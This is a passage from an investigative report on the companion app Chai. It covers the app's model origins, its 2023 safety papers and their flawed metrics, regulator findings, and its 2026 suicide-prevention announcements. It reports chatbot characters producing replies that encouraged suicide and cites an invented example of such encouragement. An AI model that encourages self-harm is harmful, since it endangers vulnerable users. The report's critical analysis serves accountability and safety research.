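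Chai had used GRPO on the app since March 2025 and reported that it increased engagement by 15%. For the DeepSeek project, Chai claims that ten times more computation brought "continuous improvement" with no plateau, but it gives no figures. It also doesn't specify whether the improvement was in users' behaviour or only in a reward model's scores, which can keep rising after users have stopped noticing a difference. Nothing in the announcement indicates that the app uses the model.

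### What "in-house" means

The identifiable bases all came from other organisations:

| Model | Base | Who trained the base | Does Chai state that it served users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6B, February 2023 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | Yes |
| 13B, April 2023 | Not named; "from scratch" | Unknown | Yes |
| Ten 24B models, October 2024 | Not named | Unknown | Yes |
| 32B, May 2025 | Probably Qwen-2.5-32B | Alibaba | Not clearly |
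| Two 235B models, December 2025 | Probably Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | Yes |
| 1.6T, listed November 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | No |

Chai's descriptions of its own work fit this pattern. Chai Research's *Applied Research* lists fine-tuning, DPO, reward models, prompt engineering and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. It doesn't mention training base models. In *Chai AI Research, 5,000+ GPU Cluster and Regulatory Compliance* (2026), the company assigns its cluster of more than 5,000 GPUs to "post-training research". Its Hugging Face account includes *WorkshopSFT*, a fine-tuned model with Mistral's architecture that may not have reached the app.

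Beauchamp told Latent Space that about five researchers get through at least 100 models a week. That pace also suggests fine-tuning, since a team that size could easily produce 100 fine-tuned variants in a week but could not train 100 large models from scratch.

"In-house" on Chai therefore most plausibly means that the company post-trained a model on its users' behaviour and runs it on computers it controls. This is substantial work and can change a character's manner a great deal. The 13-billion-parameter model of April 2023 may be an exception, since Chai says it trained that model from scratch, but it has published no evidence for this.

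## What did Chai do to make its models safer, and did it work?

Chai's first response to the Belgian case was a crisis feature. Beauchamp told Vice that his team had "worked around the clock" on it after hearing about the death. When a user discussed something that might be unsafe, the app would show helpful text underneath, as Twitter and Instagram do. He sent Vice a screenshot in which someone asked a character called Emiko what she thought of suicide. Emiko gave a suicide hotline and added, "It's pretty bad if you ask me."

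Vice's staff then tried the app, and it still produced very harmful content about suicide. Journalists at De Standaard and Business Insider also got harmful replies from Chai's characters. These few tests can't show how often this happened to ordinary users, but Vice's request was explicit, the easiest kind for a filter to catch, and the app still answered it.

Adding text below a reply also doesn't change the reply. The same model still writes as the same character, so a user could see a helpline directly under an answer that encourages self-harm. Preventing this requires changing the model or blocking some messages, and Chai's researchers tried both in 2023.

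### Does a safer model lose users?

*Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, April 2023) compared five models on the safety of their replies and their 30-day retention. The paper doesn't mention the Belgian case. A 30-day test published in April must have begun by March, so the researchers had probably planned it before La Libre's report on 28 March.

The baseline was GPT-J fine-tuned on fiction, for which the paper links to lit-6B. The researchers found that it produced some unsafe language, so they trained it further on "safer literature". They then trained two more models from this second one, the first on all of users' edits to replies and the other only on edits that passed OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that flags hateful, sexual or violent text. The fifth model was the one trained on all the edits, with a moderation layer added when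 it went live.

Chai didn't remove unsafe text from the whole training process, because a model that has never seen any may respond badly when a user writes some, for example by repeating it.

To score the results, the researchers used a different classifier, toxic-bert, which estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. Using OpenAI's tool again would have favoured the model that had learned from its selections. They ran toxic-bert on 10,000 replies from each model and calculated

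safety score = 1 − average threat score

where each threat score lies between 0 and 1. Two replies with threat scores of 0.1 and 0.7 average 0.4, which gives a safety score of 60%. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of replies were safe.

| Model | Safety score | 30-day retention compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.5% | – |
| Safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Safer literature, then filtered user edits | 70.2% | +20.6% |
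| Safer literature, then all user edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Safer literature, then all user edits, plus moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that a company can moderate its models without losing users. They compare the same model with and without the moderation layer, and the version with the layer was safer and had higher retention. However, the paper gives no group sizes or margins of error. In Chai's March experiments, the margins on retention were about 4.5 points, so the 6.9-point difference in retention here may be real, but its size is uncertain. It is also unclear whether the layer blocked messages from users or replies to them, because Lu and colleagues write that it rejected unsafe "user responses", which could mean either.

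The model trained on all the edits kept more users than the one trained only on the safe edits, and the researchers concede that training on edits may matter more for retention than safety does. But filtering out the unsafe edits also left the safer model with fewer examples, and they don't report how many they removed. The safer model may have kept fewer users because it had less data, rather than because people missed the unsafe language.

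Training on unfiltered user edits also made the model much less safe. Its score fell 14.3 points from the 60.0% of the safer-literature version it was built from, which more than undid the benefit of the safer books. The paper describes the drop as almost 5% because it measures from the original baseline.

The paper also claims that the best level of safety for retention lies between 62.2% and 70.2%, but five models can't establish that. In order of increasing safety score, their retention gains are 27.6, 0, 13.7, 34.5 and 20.6, which is not a curve with a single peak. From the third model to the fourth, the safety score rises by only 2.2 points while the retention gain rises by 20.8. Something besides safety must explain most of that increase, and the obvious candidate is the training on users' edits. The paper's chart plots only "the safer models", which leaves out part of the problem.

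### The June 2023 framework

Two months later, Lu and colleagues described a safety framework for the whole platform. Its most distinctive part was a test for new characters. Before a character became available to other users, the system:

1. fed the character thousands of past conversations from Chai's logs;
2. collected the replies that it gave at the end of them;
3. ran an automatic safety classifier on those replies;
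4. discarded the character if the results suggested that it was not safe enough.

This is a sensible use of the logs, since real users write things that a tester might never think of. But the paper doesn't name the classifier or give the pass mark or the share of characters that failed. The test also puts a character into conversations that users had with other characters and checks what it writes next, so it can't show how the character would behave over six weeks with one person.

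A second classifier blocked unsafe profile pictures, which doesn't affect what a character writes. The framework also included regular retraining on recent conversations as a safety measure, to help the model keep up with changes in what people write about. As Chai's own April experiment shows, this risks making a model less safe if users push it towards unsafe language. The framework paper doesn't mention filtering the conversations first.

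Staff could also use Chai's logs to trace a reply that a user had reported, and they periodically reviewed some conversations. Lu and colleagues put the traffic at two million conversations a day, averaging 500 words each, or about a billion words in total. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 67 hours to read a thousandth of a day's conversations, so staff were unlikely to come across a user in trouble by chance.

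The evidence that the framework worked was a single measure, the share of words in each day's conversations that were "not safe for work" (NSFW):

NSFW ratio = NSFW words ÷ all words

The researchers compiled a dictionary of such words, covering hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They report that the ratio fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and conclude that the model "is safe to be deployed in real-world settings".

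A falling ratio means that the conversations contained fewer of these words. Chai compared the app before and after each update without a control group, so the comparison can't establish what caused the drop. The count also seems to include what users wrote, so the ratio could fall because different people joined or users moved on to other subjects.

### Could these measures have detected the harm?

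By Chai's measure, the app had already become safer twice before Pierre talked to Eliza, probably in early 2023.

The training filter may not have covered self-harm. The April paper lists six categories that Chai used to exclude text: hate, threatening hate, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence and graphic violence. Self-harm isn't among them, although the June paper includes it among OpenAI's moderation categories. The April list may be incomplete, since Chai also describes using the moderation tool's overall verdict of safe or unsafe. But if it is complete, an edit that encouraged self-harm could have passed the filter and become training data.

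A larger problem is that gentle encouragement often contains no unsafe words. Take this invented reply:

"Come and join me, I'll be waiting for you."

In a conversation about meeting for coffee, this is a friendly invitation. Written to someone who has been talking about dying in order to be with the character, it is encouragement to die. Its NSFW ratio is 0 out of 9 in both cases. Now take a reply that a worried friend might send:

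"I'm worried about you. Are you thinking about suicide?"

If the dictionary contains the word "suicide", this scores 1 out of 9. The measure ranks the caring question as less safe than the invitation, and Chai's figures would improve if a model learned to avoid the subject.

The April safety score has a similar weakness. Its formula scores each reply without the conversation that gives it meaning, and a toxicity classifier mainly detects abuse. The lines Vice quoted from Eliza expressed love, jealousy and a promise of living together in paradise, none of which is abusive.

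Other parts of the exchange were easier to detect. Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, said that the conversations included concrete discussion of suicide, and Claire said that her husband had asked Eliza whether she would save the planet if he killed himself. A filter on users' messages should catch a question like that. The crisis feature, which neither paper tests, was therefore better suited to the reported harm than anything they measured, if it worked reliably and also stopped the character from playing along.

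### What the Australian regulator found

More detailed information came out because Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to Chai and three other companion services in October 2025. It asked how they had protected children between July and September that year. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, summarises their answers. The regulator did not run its own technical tests, but it expected truthful answers, and its notices carry civil penalties.

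According to eSafety, Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, two and a half years after Beauchamp told Vice that the crisis feature was in place. Either Chai had dropped the feature, or the feature did too little for eSafety to count it.

Chai's answers to eSafety complicate the finding, because the company said that when its classifiers detected an intention to self-harm, a different model took over and provided "resources and de-escalation". The most likely explanation is timing. Chai also said it was still "rolling out" a system for refusing and redirecting such messages, and eSafety lists real-time redirection among the improvements companies had made or planned since receiving the notices.

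This design is better than a text under the reply, because the character no longer writes the answer. Chai's detection method had improved too. The company said it classified the intention behind a message instead of looking for keywords. It had rejected sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text is positive or negative, as unsuitable for fiction. That objection is fair, since a sad story doesn't mean the user is in crisis. But someone in crisis may express it through a story, and Chai gave no figures on how well its classifiers distinguish such messages from ordinary fiction. It described its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low.

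Chai screened users' messages on 33% of its models but not on another 22%. An outside partner hosted a further 11% and checked the messages it received. eSafety wouldn't expect such checks on the remaining third. These percentages would fit a total of nine models, with two unscreened.

Chai used a reward model to prevent harmful replies from the models it hosted itself. The partner did not check replies. The reward model's effectiveness depends largely on how it weighs safety against engagement, which eSafety's summary doesn't cover.

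Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety, including moderators and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. Two of the other three companies had no dedicated safety staff, and Character.AI had 37. Over the three months, Chai confirmed 28 user reports about self-harm material worldwide. That is a small number for an app with millions of users, probably because people rarely report a character they are attached to.

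The regulator also found that Chai took no action against users below its minimum age. Chai later told eSafety that it no longer offered free access in Australia from 8 March 2026. In a press release that month, Chai described "enhanced age-verification protocols" for Australian users. If this refers to the new subscription requirement, it overstates the change, because paying for an app doesn't prove that someone is an adult.

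### Chai's announcements in 2026

On 21 February 2026, a month before eSafety published its findings, Chai (2026) announced a real-time classifier for suicide and self-harm. The company wrote that its AI should respond with compassion and point people towards helplines, professionals, friends or family. It also claimed to follow the guidelines of the International Association for Suicide Prevention, but did not say which ones or whether anyone outside the company had checked. The announcement gives no results, such as how many at-risk users the classifier detects or misses.

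A second announcement followed on 12 July, while Apple was reviewing the app for the App Store. Chai (2026) wrote it as an interview, with an unnamed writer who had received a "first exclusive look" at the new version. Beauchamp called this version the safest yet. His team had worked from 9am to 9pm on a Saturday to finish "an entirely new AI governance system", which he said gave staff more tools for overseeing the AI.

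Red teaming is the only method that the release explains. Staff try to get around the app's safeguards, fix the weaknesses they find and start again. This is standard practice, and it should catch the kind of direct request that Vice made in 2023. It is less likely to catch a conversation that slowly turns dangerous when a lonely user isn't trying to get around the safeguards. The release gives no measurements for either case, and they are especially important for a system finished in "record time".

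Apple reviews every new version of an iPhone app, so the review alone was not a sign of trouble. Its outcome is unclear. Chai's company profile on the jobs site Simplify, which is weak evidence, says the app disappeared from the App Store on 22 October 2026 and that Chai launched a web version that month where users kept their chats and subscriptions. Neither Apple nor Chai appears to have explained the removal publicly, and Apple may have approved the July version and removed the app later for an unrelated reason. PiunikaWeb's *Chai AI no longer available on Android and iOS* (2023) reported that the app was also missing from both Apple's and Google's stores in October 2023. It later returned.

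Independent testing could provide better evidence than a store listing, but no published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to examine how Chai responds to someone at risk of suicide. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues examined a different problem, how the app replies when users say goodbye.

### Has Chai published a suicide protocol?

Since January 2026, Chai's home state of California has barred companies from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal or self-harm content. Under Senate Bill 243, as passed in 2025, the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of the protocol on its website. According to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, codes that took effect there in March 2026 require companion chatbots to provide appropriate crisis and mental health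 information, and companies that breach a direction to comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

Chai has announced two parts of such a protocol, the classifier and the helpline referrals, and the Safety Center inside its app may contain more. But its website does not appear to have a protocol that explains what triggers a referral, where the app sends people and whether the character keeps talking afterwards. The February announcement refers readers to the June 2023 framework for Chai's "comprehensive methodology", but that framework doesn't mention helplines or any other procedure for a user in crisis.

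From July 2027, the California law will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Chai's count would be the first public figure on how often its safeguards reach someone who may need them.
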